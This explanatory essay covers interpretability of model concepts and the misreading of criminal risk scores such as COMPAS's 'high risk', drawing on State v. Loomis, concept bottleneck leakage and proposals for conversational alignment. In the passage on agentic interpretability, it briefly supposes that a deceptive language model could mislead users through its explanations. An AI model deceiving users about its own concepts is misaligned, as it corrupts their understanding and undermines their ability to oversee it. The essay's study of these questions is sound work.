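Designers can build a model that has to use human concepts, instead of searching for them in a finished model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then bases its final prediction only on those. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) explains the appeal with a picture of a red sports car that a model labels "positive". Highlighting the most important pixels doesn't reveal whether the model responded to the car, its colour or its sportiness. A bottleneck model would give separate values for "car", "red" and "sporty" and show how much each contributed. A person can correct a wrong value and see how the prediction changes.

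The value a model gives for a named concept can also carry other information, a fault known as leakage. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment with pictures of simple shapes. Researchers trained a model to report the shape and size of each object, then used only these two values to predict whether the object was closer to the top right or the bottom left corner. Shape and size were unrelated to position, so the predictions should have been no better than guesses. They were better, which means that the values contained information about position.

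Marconato and colleagues measure leakage by how much the named concepts improve the best possible prediction of something they should say nothing about:

leakage = best average log-likelihood with the concepts − best average log-likelihood without them

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose half the objects are near each corner. Without the concepts, a model can do no better than giving each corner a probability of 0.5, for an average of ln 0.5 = −0.69. If leaked information lets it give the correct corner a probability of 0.8 for 80 per cent of the objects and 0.2 for the rest, the average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. The leakage is the difference between the two averages, 0.19, and would be zero if no information leaked.

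Researchers usually check a bottleneck model by measuring how often its concepts match people's labels, but this doesn't detect leakage. For example, a model might give "has a tail" a value of 0.97 for dogs and 0.91 for cats. Both values correctly indicate a tail, but the difference between them lets the model tell dogs from cats. Some researchers blame leakage on the use of values between 0 and 1 for yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues think the underlying cause is the model's failure to keep each concept separate from everything else in the input, and point out that leakage can occur even when people have labelled every concept in the training data.

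Leakage could mislead a judge in court. A bottleneck model applied to case files might score one man's "history of violence" at 0.83 and another's at 0.88, with the difference due only to where they live. The judge would see two violent histories and have no reason to suspect that the model had used the men's addresses.

### When a variable deserves a human name

Marconato and colleagues propose a condition for giving a model's variable the name of a human concept. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each of the person's own concepts, such as the colour and size of an object. The person turns one knob at a time and watches the model's variables. A variable can take the name "size" if it meets two requirements:

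- As long as size stays fixed, the variable doesn't change when the person turns any other knob.
- As size increases, the average value of the variable always rises or always falls.

In symbols, the variable *M* must have the form M = μ(G, N). Here *G* is the one human concept, *N* is random noise unrelated to anything else, and μ is a function that on average moves in only one direction as *G* increases. The second requirement rules out variables that contain the right information in a scrambled form:

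| Size of the object | Variable A | Variable B | Variable C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

Variable A, which increases with size, can be called "size", and so can variable B, which decreases as size increases. Variable C has a different value for each size, so a probe with enough examples could read size from it perfectly. But a person watching C could not easily tell what a higher value meant, so C should not be called "size".

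In the Northside and Southside example, the score differs between the districts while the chance of a new crime stays the same, so under this condition it can be called "chance of a new arrest" but not "risk of a new crime". The case is unusually easy because the example gives the true crime rates. Nobody can directly vary a real defendant's dangerousness, so a court could apply the condition only with a separate measure of crime.

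The condition also depends on whose concepts the variables stand for. Marconato and colleagues note that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient. Similarly, a statistician who uses "risk" to mean the chance of an arrest might accept that name for a variable, while a judge might not, because the judge also means how much harm the defendant might do.

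People communicate well enough without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, so perfect alignment isn't necessary. It also isn't sufficient, since a person may misread a well-named variable through inattention or information overload. A deeper limit is that variables can have the right names without supporting the usual inferences. In one of Marconato and colleagues' examples, a person knows that heating a piece of metal changes its colour. A model has one variable that matches temperature and another that matches colour, but no link from one to the other, so it would predict that the metal keeps its colour when heated. The naming condition therefore tests reference, and checking whether the model also makes the usual inferences requires testing the links between its variables.

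### Learning a machine's concept

A person can also learn a concept from a machine. The natural test is whether the person can predict the machine's verdicts, and Barbiero and colleagues define interpretability in this way. They compare the verdict a person reaches by reasoning about a case in human terms with the model's verdict translated into human terms. If the two always match, the person can interpret the model. If they match for only some cases, the model is partly interpretable.

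Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, and taught some of them to four leading grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title. Hewitt and colleagues, who describe the study, conclude that the concepts were alien but learnable. Few people could have learned them, though, because they were just beyond what the best players already knew.

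However, a person can predict a machine's verdicts without sharing its concept. If Northpointe published the weights of the COMPAS violence scale, a clerk could calculate every score correctly without believing that the total had anything to do with violence. The clerk would be like Hare's outsider, who can apply "chaste" without caring about chastity. Successful prediction is therefore good evidence that a person knows which cases a label applies to, but weaker evidence that the person knows what the label means. COMPAS may also have no concept for a person to learn.

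Conversation could help people learn from language models. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should work out what a user already understands and teach its concepts step by step. They also suggest that researchers could alter a model's internal state while talking to it and check whether its explanations fit the changes. The paper does not test either idea, and Kim and colleagues admit that both would be hard to evaluate, because what the model teaches depends on each user's replies and nobody may be able to check an explanation of something that no human knows. A deceptive model could also mislead the user.

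### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think people should coin new words for what they find in machines instead of using familiar ones. They would call the concept behind OpenAI's neuron "sentiment_M", where M stands for machine, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment. A new word also saves explanation and makes related ideas easier to name. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not easily talk about houseboats and courthouses.

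The researchers tested the idea by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. For each word, they trained only its vector, using examples of preferred answers, and left the rest of the model unchanged. People can then use the word in ordinary requests. One word stood for a human idea of how long an answer should be, and another for variety between answers. A third, "good_M", stood for the model's own idea of a good answer. Using it in requests helped the researchers see what kinds of answer the model rates highly.

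Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts is more likely to widen once machines can do things that no human can. Some people instead expect the concepts to converge as models improve, which would make new words unnecessary. Others think existing words are enough, since people can describe any new concept at greater length. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think it would make conversation too cumbersome.

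A more basic objection is that they assume humans and machines have different concepts. Durstewitz and Buehler's participants had different conceptions even of a jacket, but people don't need a separate word for each conception. If a model's "sentiment" differs from ours only in its typical examples, the ordinary word is adequate. A new word makes more sense when the model's variable fails the naming condition or sorts unusual cases differently from people. It would also keep readers from wrongly assuming they already know what the output means, although someone would still have to find out and explain it.

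## How "high risk" is misread, and what has been tried

Someone who meets a new word such as "sentiment_M" knows that there is something to learn. Someone who reads a COMPAS sheet sees two familiar words, "high risk", and can misread them in at least four ways:

- Taking a rank for a probability, so that 8 out of 10 becomes an 80 per cent chance of a new crime.
- Taking a rate found in a group for a fact about one person.
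- Taking a prediction for a judgement of someone's character or of what he deserves.
- Taking a word such as "moderate" in a different sense from other readers or the tool's designers.

All four can happen even if the model predicts exactly what its designers wanted, so they are in addition to any mismatch between arrests and crimes. They are also hard to observe. A judge who passes a long sentence after seeing a high score may have misunderstood the score, or may have understood it and believe that people who are likely to be arrested again belong in prison.

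### A rank read as a probability

COMPAS scores are deciles, which divide a comparison group into ten equal parts. A man who scores 8 has a higher weighted sum than about 70 per cent of that group, but the rank alone doesn't show how often people like him reoffend. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) explains that scores of 1 to 4 for failure to appear count as low because they are clearly below average. If the average person in the comparison group had a 50 per cent chance of missing court, someone with a 40 per cent chance could therefore be "low risk".

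The ranks do carry information. In the New York study of people on probation, DCJS, the state's criminal justice agency, found that each score covered about a tenth of the 16,303 cases and that the rearrest rate rose with every step. But a reader who turns ranks into percentages by adding a zero would overestimate the chance of rearrest in all three bands:

| Label | Ranks | Average rank read as a percentage | Actual rearrest rate |
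|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1–4 | 25% | 16.9% |
| Medium | 5–7 | 60% | 32.7% |
| High | 8–10 | 90% | 53.8% |

Ranks also hide changes in the overall level of crime. Each decile contains about a tenth of the comparison group, so about 30 per cent of the group will always have scores of 8 to 10. If everyone's chance of a new arrest fell by half, the same people would still be labelled "high risk".

A person's rank depends on the comparison group too, and Northpointe lets each agency choose one. The options include people in community corrections, people in jail, prison inmates and a mixture of all three. Suppose a man has a 40 per cent chance of a new arrest. With invented figures for how many people in each group have lower sums than his, he could get any of the three labels:

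| Comparison group | Share with lower sums | Rank | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community corrections | 75% | 8 | High |
| Mixture | 62% | 7 | Medium |
| Prison inmates | 35% | 4 | Low |

Wisconsin officials had to make this choice themselves. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report on the state's use of COMPAS, used 17,593 assessments from community corrections and 3,546 from prisons to look for the best comparison group for future assessments. Until then, the state had compared both populations with the same mixed group.

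Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, told the trial court that a judge doesn't know how COMPAS compares a defendant with other people, or even whether those people are from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how the tool handled gender. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, the state's lawyers argued that COMPAS compares each offender with others of the same gender. If they were right, a man and a woman who both score 8 may have quite different chances of a new arrest, since women as a group reoffend less.

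None of this proves that judges mistake a rank for a percentage. The Loomis judge's quoted remarks contain no percentage, so they aren't evidence that he did. They do show that he had the "high risk" label without a reoffending rate for it.

### A group rate read as a fact about one person

Thompson compared COMPAS with car insurance, where companies sort drivers into groups and set a price for each. An insurer can charge every 19-year-old more without believing that any particular one drives badly. But the judge told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as "an individual" at high risk, which goes beyond describing a group. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin explained that a score only compares information about an individual with data on a similar group, and doesn't predict the specific likelihood that he will reoffend.

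Taken literally, this warning is odd, because a judge deciding what to do with one man can hardly use a score that has no bearing on him. In New York, about 54 of every 100 people in the high band had a new arrest. If the judge knows nothing else about a man in that band, 54 per cent is a sensible estimate of his chance of a new arrest. It would be a mistake to conclude that he will reoffend, or to keep the 54 per cent after learning something that sets him apart from the group. For example, the group's rate is a poor guide to a man whose record consists of burglaries through upstairs windows and who has since lost the use of his legs.

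Wisconsin's corrections department predicts that staff will disagree with the tool in about 10 per cent of cases, because of circumstances the tool doesn't account for. The developers encourage staff to override the score when their professional judgement supports doing so.

A score that seems to describe one person can depend on what happened to someone else. *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, by Sarah Cen, James Siderius and three colleagues, gives the example of a job applicant whom a hiring tool rates as having a 20 per cent chance of success. The figure might be low because of the applicant's abilities, or because the applicant studied chemistry and the only other chemistry graduate at the company did badly. In the second case, an employer who read the score as a measure of ability would be wrong, and the applicant would have had no chance to respond to the real reason for it.

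It is less clear that this mistake harmed Loomis. His COMPAS report listed 12 earlier arrests, 4 new charges or arrests while on probation and at least 5 returns to custody while on parole. A judge could have concluded from those facts alone that he was likely to reoffend, without confusing him with a group.

### A prediction read as a judgement of character

Courts punish people partly for what they have done, while a risk score is about what they may do next. At Loomis's sentencing the prosecutor conflated the two, listing the high risk of violence, the high risk of recidivism and the high pretrial risk, and arguing that all of them were factors in determining the appropriate sentence. In an opinion that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin quotes, the Supreme Court of Indiana had already suggested a link between scores and character. It wrote that such tools help a judge weigh, among other things,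 the "character and attitudes" that make a new crime unlikely. But the Indiana court also held that scores should not serve as aggravating or mitigating circumstances.

The questions behind a COMPAS score show why it is a poor measure of character. Räz reports that they include whether the defendant's parents have ever been in jail or prison and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. Having a father in prison may well make an arrest more likely, but nobody deserves a longer sentence for it. Not every answer affects every score, and Northpointe keeps the details secret, so a judge can't tell how much of a high score comes from the defendant's own conduct.

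Still, not everyone who lengthens a sentence because of a score has misread it. Someone who believes that the main purpose of punishment is to prevent crime can keep a man in prison because he is likely to reoffend, while agreeing that he is no more to blame than someone with a low score. The prosecutor's argument fits this view as well as it fits the misreading. To know which he held, one would have to ask the prosecutor whether he thought a high score made Loomis more blameworthy or only more dangerous.

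### One word, several readings

FOTRES, the Swiss and German tool, gives each offender a score from 0 to 4 in half steps, with a verbal label such as "low to moderate" for 1.5, "moderate" for 2 and "moderate to high" for 2.5. According to Räz, forensic staff in German-speaking Swiss cantons have to use it when they assess high-risk offenders. One official might take "moderate to high" to mean that 20 per cent of such offenders commit the offence again, and another might take it to mean 60 per cent. Since FOTRES gives neither a rate nor a period, the officials couldn't tell from the score sheet that they disagree.

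The scale's fine gradations may make the problem worse, because a reader who sees both "moderate" and "moderate to high" could reasonably suppose that each has an exact meaning. The labels only establish an order, in which 2.5 is worse than 2.

COMPAS's designers defined "low" risk as below average. A judge who hears that a defendant has a low risk of missing court probably thinks he is unlikely to miss it. That is true if most people in the comparison group attend, but if most don't, a defendant can have a below-average risk and still be likely to miss court.

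Numbers don't remove every ambiguity. Cen and colleagues list five things that a 20 per cent chance of rain in Boston might mean, including these:

- It will rain for about a fifth of the day.
- It would rain on 20 out of 100 days with the same weather conditions.
- Two meteorologists out of ten said that it would rain.
- It will certainly rain, but only on a fifth of the city.
- It will certainly rain, and 20 per cent describes how heavily.

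Someone dressed for an important event might take an umbrella on the last reading but not on the third. The last reading also resembles a mistake a judge could make with a risk score, which is to think a high score predicts serious harm when it means that an arrest is likely, even if only for a minor offense.

The way a number is written also affects how people read it. Cen and colleagues say it is well known that people take "70 percent" to be less likely than "7 out of 10". They also report that people often prefer a medicine that is 97 per cent effective to one that is 96.9 per cent effective, even though the 97 could be rounded up from 96.5. They present both as established findings and did not test them, and neither finding concerns judges.

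Researchers could test labels directly by giving many judges the same sheet and asking each to write down what percentage "medium" means. Wide differences in their answers would show that they read the word differently. Their views about punishment would not affect the result, because they would not be choosing a sentence.

### Misunderstanding or disagreement over policy

Studies of officials' decisions, by contrast, rarely separate misunderstanding from other causes. One design compares defendants just on either side of a cut-off. Those at the top of rank 7 and the bottom of rank 8 have almost the same weighted sums, but the first group is labelled "medium" and the second "high". If judges treat the second group much more harshly, the label or the rank is probably the reason. But the judges may have understood it correctly and been following, for instance, a local rule that high-risk defendants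 need closer supervision.

In *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, the philosopher Dasha Pruss discusses research by Megan Stevenson and Alex Albright on how Kentucky judges responded to risk scores when setting bail. Pruss reports that judges were more likely to override a low-risk assessment and impose harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when he was white.

This finding counts against the idea that judges simply do what a tool recommends, but it has several possible explanations. Judges might misread "low risk" as something worse when the defendant is Black, because of their own associations. They might understand the label but trust it less for Black defendants. They might also have had other information about the defendants, or have treated Black defendants more harshly whatever they believed about risk. Asking judges to estimate each defendant's chance of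 a new arrest before they set bail would help separate these explanations. If their estimates were the same for both groups but their decisions still differed, a misreading of the label would not be the reason.

A field study in England shows how people can reject a tool's idea of risk without misunderstanding it. Tyler Reinmund spent five months studying the introduction of a predictive risk model at a social care organisation. As Reinmund (2023) explains in *A Human-Centered Approach to Aligning Risk Constructs in Machine Learning*, social care staff learn to treat risk in three ways that the model does not:

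- As dependent on context, because a person's surroundings can make a risk better or worse.
- As partly up to the person concerned, who should have a say in what counts as a risk.
- As tied to a proposed course of action, and not as something a person simply has.

The model treated a given risk as the same for everyone and assigned it without asking the person. Living alone, for example, may be dangerous for a widower who sees nobody and harmless for one whose neighbours call every day. A model that counts it equally for both men simplifies the facts, and its designers could reduce that simplification with better data. But if the second man says that he values his independence and doesn't regard living alone as a risk, better data won't settle the matter. Staff who side with him disagree with the designers about who should decide what counts as a risk.

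Reinmund suggests the mismatch is one reason social care staff resist such models. Staff may also resist because they fear for their jobs or distrust computers, and a study of one organisation can't show how much each reason contributes.

### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He said that he could not check the score's accuracy because the method was secret, that the score relied on group data when he had a right to an individual sentence, and that it took his gender into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments, reasoning that he could check the listed answers about his own record, that the score was only one piece of information among many, and that allowing for gender made the tool more accurate.

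However, the court limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may the scores be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. And every presentence report that includes COMPAS scores must list these limits together with five cautions:

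- The company has relied on trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question whether the scores classify too many minority offenders as high risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and agencies must keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change.
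- Its developers designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The second caution addresses the confusion between groups and individuals. The limit on severity addresses desert, and the court supports it by quoting scholars who hold that risk should not be a reason to give offenders more time than they "morally deserve". But the list doesn't explain that a score of 8 isn't an 80 per cent chance, define "low", "medium" or "high", or give the share of people labelled "high" who are arrested again. The fourth caution comes closest to explaining the score, since a judge who reads that COMPAS compares defendants with a sample might work out that the score is a rank.

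The limits are also hard to apply. A judge may consider the score when asking whether a defendant would be safe under supervision, but may not use it to decide whether he goes to prison. When the choice is between probation and prison, these are nearly the same question. The Loomis judge mentioned the risk tools while ruling out probation. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin still upheld the sentence, because the judge had other reasons for it and, in the court's view, had given the score little or no weight.

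The case also doesn't show that warnings work. The presentence report already contained the limits on using the score to decide severity or imprisonment, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin took this as proof that the sentencing judge knew them. He still cited the score when he explained why he refused probation. Either he misunderstood the warning or he thought his use of the score complied with it. One case can't show how often warnings succeed. The court ordered the new cautions without citing any test of whether judges read scores differently after seeing them.

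Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the decision in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* but wrote that a judge who considers COMPAS must set out "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record. That record could reveal misreadings that a warning fails to prevent. If a judge writes "the defendant scored 8, so he will probably commit a violent crime", a lawyer can point out the error on appeal.

It would work less well if judges' written reasons differed from their real ones. Pruss describes an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges invented cases, varying how strongly precedent supported the defendant and whether his personal characteristics were appealing. These legally irrelevant characteristics predicted the judges' decisions better than precedent did, yet the judges' written reasons referred only to legal principles. The Loomis judge may likewise have been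 sincere but wrong when he said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS.

### How a tool might change its users' concepts

So far, the judge has misread the score without changing his own concept of risk. Pruss argues that a predictive tool can also change the concepts, assumptions and aims that people take for granted in the field where they use it. She calls this "domain distortion", and it could happen even if the tool were perfectly accurate and treated every group alike.

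Her first example concerns how judges apply the law. Legal formalists hold that legal rules have one discoverable meaning, so that each case has one correct result. Legal realists reply that judges also have to consider what the law is for and how circumstances have changed. Pruss argues as follows:

1. People introduce risk scores partly to limit judges' discretion and make sentences more consistent.
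2. This presupposes that a mechanical procedure can get the right recommendation from the rules and the facts.
3. That is a formalist assumption, and many legal scholars reject formalism.
4. A court that adopts the scores for this purpose therefore takes on a disputed view of law, even if the scores contain no bias.

The second step is the weak point. A COMPAS score is a forecast, not a proposed sentence, and a judge can use it without thinking that it settles the case, just as a doctor can use a blood test without thinking that medicine is mechanical. Pruss accepts that the effect depends on how much the score influences the final decision. She suspects that overworked judges may defer to it because people tend to trust automated sources too much, but notes that the Kentucky findings suggest something more complicated.

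Her second example bears more directly on the meaning of "high risk". Courts traditionally separate the question of guilt from the choice of punishment. A risk score makes the sentence for a present crime depend partly on crimes the person might commit later. It also uses facts such as education and family relationships that have nothing to do with past offending. According to Pruss, a court that sentences people this way has in effect decided that punishment exists to control crime rather than to give people what they deserve, possibly without anyone having argued for that decision.

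One objection is that older reforms did the same. American federal sentencing guidelines, which stem from a 1984 law, use a grid of 258 boxes to set punishments partly by criminal history. Pruss answers that the commission that wrote them allowed criminal history to be used but excluded characteristics such as age, even where these predict reoffending, because they have little moral significance. The guidelines therefore tied punishment more closely to what offenders deserve than COMPAS does. She concedes that judges considered the risk of reoffending long before algorithms existed, so the tools may only have made an existing practice more explicit.

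If Pruss is right, people may come to share the tool's concept by giving up their own. After years of reading score sheets, a judge might use "high risk" for anyone who scores 8 or more. He would then no longer misread the label, because he would use the phrase for the same people who are labeled that way on the sheet. The drawback is that if a lawyer objected that her client had only ever stolen from shops, the judge might not see what this had to do with risk.

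The Loomis opinion contains a hint of such a change. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin writes that the scores can identify groups of "high-risk offenders", so it seems to accept that the people COMPAS puts in the top band are the high-risk ones. This is slight evidence, since the court may just have borrowed the phrase from the developers' guide. Pruss says researchers still need to find out how strong these effects are in practice. They could compare how judges in one state explained their sentences before and after its courts adopted a tool.

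### Printing rates and renaming scores

The most obvious remedy for confusing ranks with probabilities is to print the rate. A sheet based on the New York study could read: "Of every 100 people with scores from 8 to 10, about 54 had a new arrest and 46 did not." This would correct the reader who thought a score of 9 meant 90 per cent, and would give "high" the same meaning for every reader. Mentioning the 46 might also discourage a judge from treating the prediction as certain. Printing the rate would not change the mind of a judge who thinks that the 54 deserve longer sentences.

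Printing a rate requires local data. Wisconsin had no validation study at the time of the Loomis decision, so a sheet there could only have used a rate from elsewhere. The sheet should also state which outcome the rate measures and over what period, since "20 per cent" means little without them, as Cen and colleagues' example of the rain shows.

Agencies could instead agree on a few common levels and define each by a range of rates. "Moderate" would then mean the same on every tool's sheet, so readers would have to learn only one set of definitions. But tools predict different outcomes. If the levels depended only on the rate, Carter the shoplifter and Doyle, whose next arrest would be for assault, would get the same label. If they also depended on the harm, somebody would have to weigh the offences against each other.

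Renaming a score after the variable it predicts, such as "chance of a new arrest", makes clear that it predicts arrests rather than danger. The closest thing to a test of this remedy is discouraging. Gouldin found that judges speak of flight risk even when a tool's label doesn't. A new name may fail if the law or court custom requires judges to answer a question in the old terms.

### Adjusting the score to the reader

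Designers could also change the score to compensate for the reader's mistakes instead of correcting them. If an employer underestimates women's qualifications, for instance, a tool could be trained to raise women's scores until the employer made more accurate decisions. The aim would be the best results from the person and the machine together, whatever the person took the score to mean.

Cen and colleagues think this makes sense in many settings but is not enough by itself. They imagine a patient who can choose between surgery and a strict regime of diet and exercise. Without surgery, the true chance that the condition will get worse is 0.7. The tool has learned that this doctor tends to advise against surgery and that most patients can't keep to the regime, so it reports 0.9. The patient may make the choice that is best for most people, but leaves believing there is almost no hope without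 an operation. A patient who could have kept to the regime would not have the information needed to choose it.

They raise three more problems. If the doctor reads a new study and becomes more willing to operate, the tool will keep exaggerating until it has enough new data. Two doctors whose tools adjust in opposite directions may form different beliefs about the same symptoms. Users who discover these adjustments may also stop trusting the tool.

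Tuning the number to produce a certain decision is worse for shared meaning than leaving it alone. A reader who misunderstands an unadjusted 0.7 can learn what it means, but even a careful reader can't recover the chance of illness from a tuned number without knowing how the tool has assessed that reader.

### Specifications and training

Cen and colleagues prefer a written specification, like the instructions that come with an electrical appliance. Designers would have to state what the inputs and outputs mean, where the training data came from, what the main parts of the system do and what the goal of the training was. They would also have to tell users whenever the system changed. Cen and colleagues suggest that users of the health software that predicted spending might have noticed its bias earlier with such a document.

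This is plausible, because the words "predicted cost" in a specification would have given a doctor reason to ask about patients who can't get care. But Cen and colleagues present no test, and they admit that users may lack the background to understand what they read. Designers may also not know what to write, though having to write a specification would at least force them to find out. According to Cen and colleagues, the outputs of many neural networks are treated as probabilities only because they fall between 0 and 1, with little evidence that they are probabilities in any sense that can be checked.

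Training could help readers who would never open such a document, and the exercise of writing down what "medium" means could teach them as well as test them. A judge who answered 60 per cent would learn that the New York rate was 33 per cent. A trainer would have to test him again to find out whether he would remember it in a busy courtroom months later.

Reinmund divides the possible solutions into two kinds. One gives users feedback, instructions or explanations so that they understand correctly how the system works. The other involves professionals in designing the system so that it fits the way they already work. Instructions suit the judge who mistakes a rank for a probability, but they are less useful to social care staff who understand the model and object to it. Those staff might be satisfied only by a model that lets clients say what they regard as a risk. The study doesn't measure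 whether either approach reduces the mismatch.

### Repairing a mismatch in conversation

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes that people and AI systems should be able to resolve misunderstandings by talking, as people usually do with each other. In its main example, someone asks a system to make a poster more appealing to a five-year-old. The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted less text and bolder shapes. Both interpretations fit the request, and the person can see only the finished poster, not the interpretation behind it.

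Their solution is for the system to display its interpretation so that the user can correct it. They break an interpretation down into parts, such as the features that matter, the value each should have, the constraints, the goals and the importance of each feature. Two interpretations can differ in any of these. Applied to a language model that is drafting a presentence report, which is not one of their examples, a comparison might look like this:

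| Part of the interpretation of "high risk" | Model | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which events count | Any new arrest | Violent offences |
| Period | Two years | The length of a probation order |
| Compared with whom | All defendants | People convicted of similar crimes |
| Most important fact | Number of earlier arrests | Injuries to earlier victims |

Once the user can see the differences, they can make what Subramonyam and colleagues call alignment moves. The judge could remove minor offences from the list, give an example of a case that should not count, or ask the model to assume that the defendant returns to the same address as his former victim. The model responds to each move, and the exchange continues until the remaining differences between their conceptions no longer matter for the task.

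This would help most with words that readers take in different senses, and it might also reveal when someone has mistaken a rank for a probability. It can't work with COMPAS, which cannot respond. The displayed interpretation also need not match what happens inside the model, as Subramonyam and colleagues acknowledge. A model might show "violent offences only" and still be influenced by several arrests for theft. The judge would then be more confident in the label without good reason.

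Subramonyam and colleagues haven't tested the approach. They describe how a repair might have gone for problems that users reported with three earlier systems, which were for writing quiz questions, making computer art and drafting essays. They say they can't be sure a mismatch of concepts caused those problems, and that researchers still need to find out whether such tools work better than ordinary prompting.

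Two small experiments give some idea of how people respond when an AI system discusses the meaning of a word with them. In *What Do You Mean?*, Habibi, Ha and colleagues (2025) first had 20 people use a scripted chatbot to plan a good activity for a friend's last day in San Francisco. The chatbot suggested that "good" meant "thrilling", and 15 people agreed. It then mentioned that the friend loved baking and that a bakery was offering a class, which would not be thrilling. Twelve of the 15 chose the class.

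The researchers treat this as a shift in what participants meant by "good", but the participants may instead have changed their minds about the friend. Someone who thinks throughout that a good activity is one the friend will enjoy would also give up the thrilling plan on learning that the friend likes to bake. Similarly, Burge's patient changed his mind about his thigh without changing what he meant by "arthritis".

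In the second experiment, 16 people had similar conversations with a language model that could respond freely. Of the 11 who completed the survey afterwards, 7 felt the model had followed their definitions in its final suggestions and 4 felt it had not. Some participants found its repeated attempts to agree on a meaning pushy, and one called this "forcing".

Participants gave the scripted chatbot an average of 4.9 out of 7 for helping them clarify what they meant by quality, significantly above the neutral 4, even though the researchers had written all its lines in advance. A judge could likewise finish a conversation about "high risk" with a clearer idea of his own concept and wrongly assume that the system now shared it.
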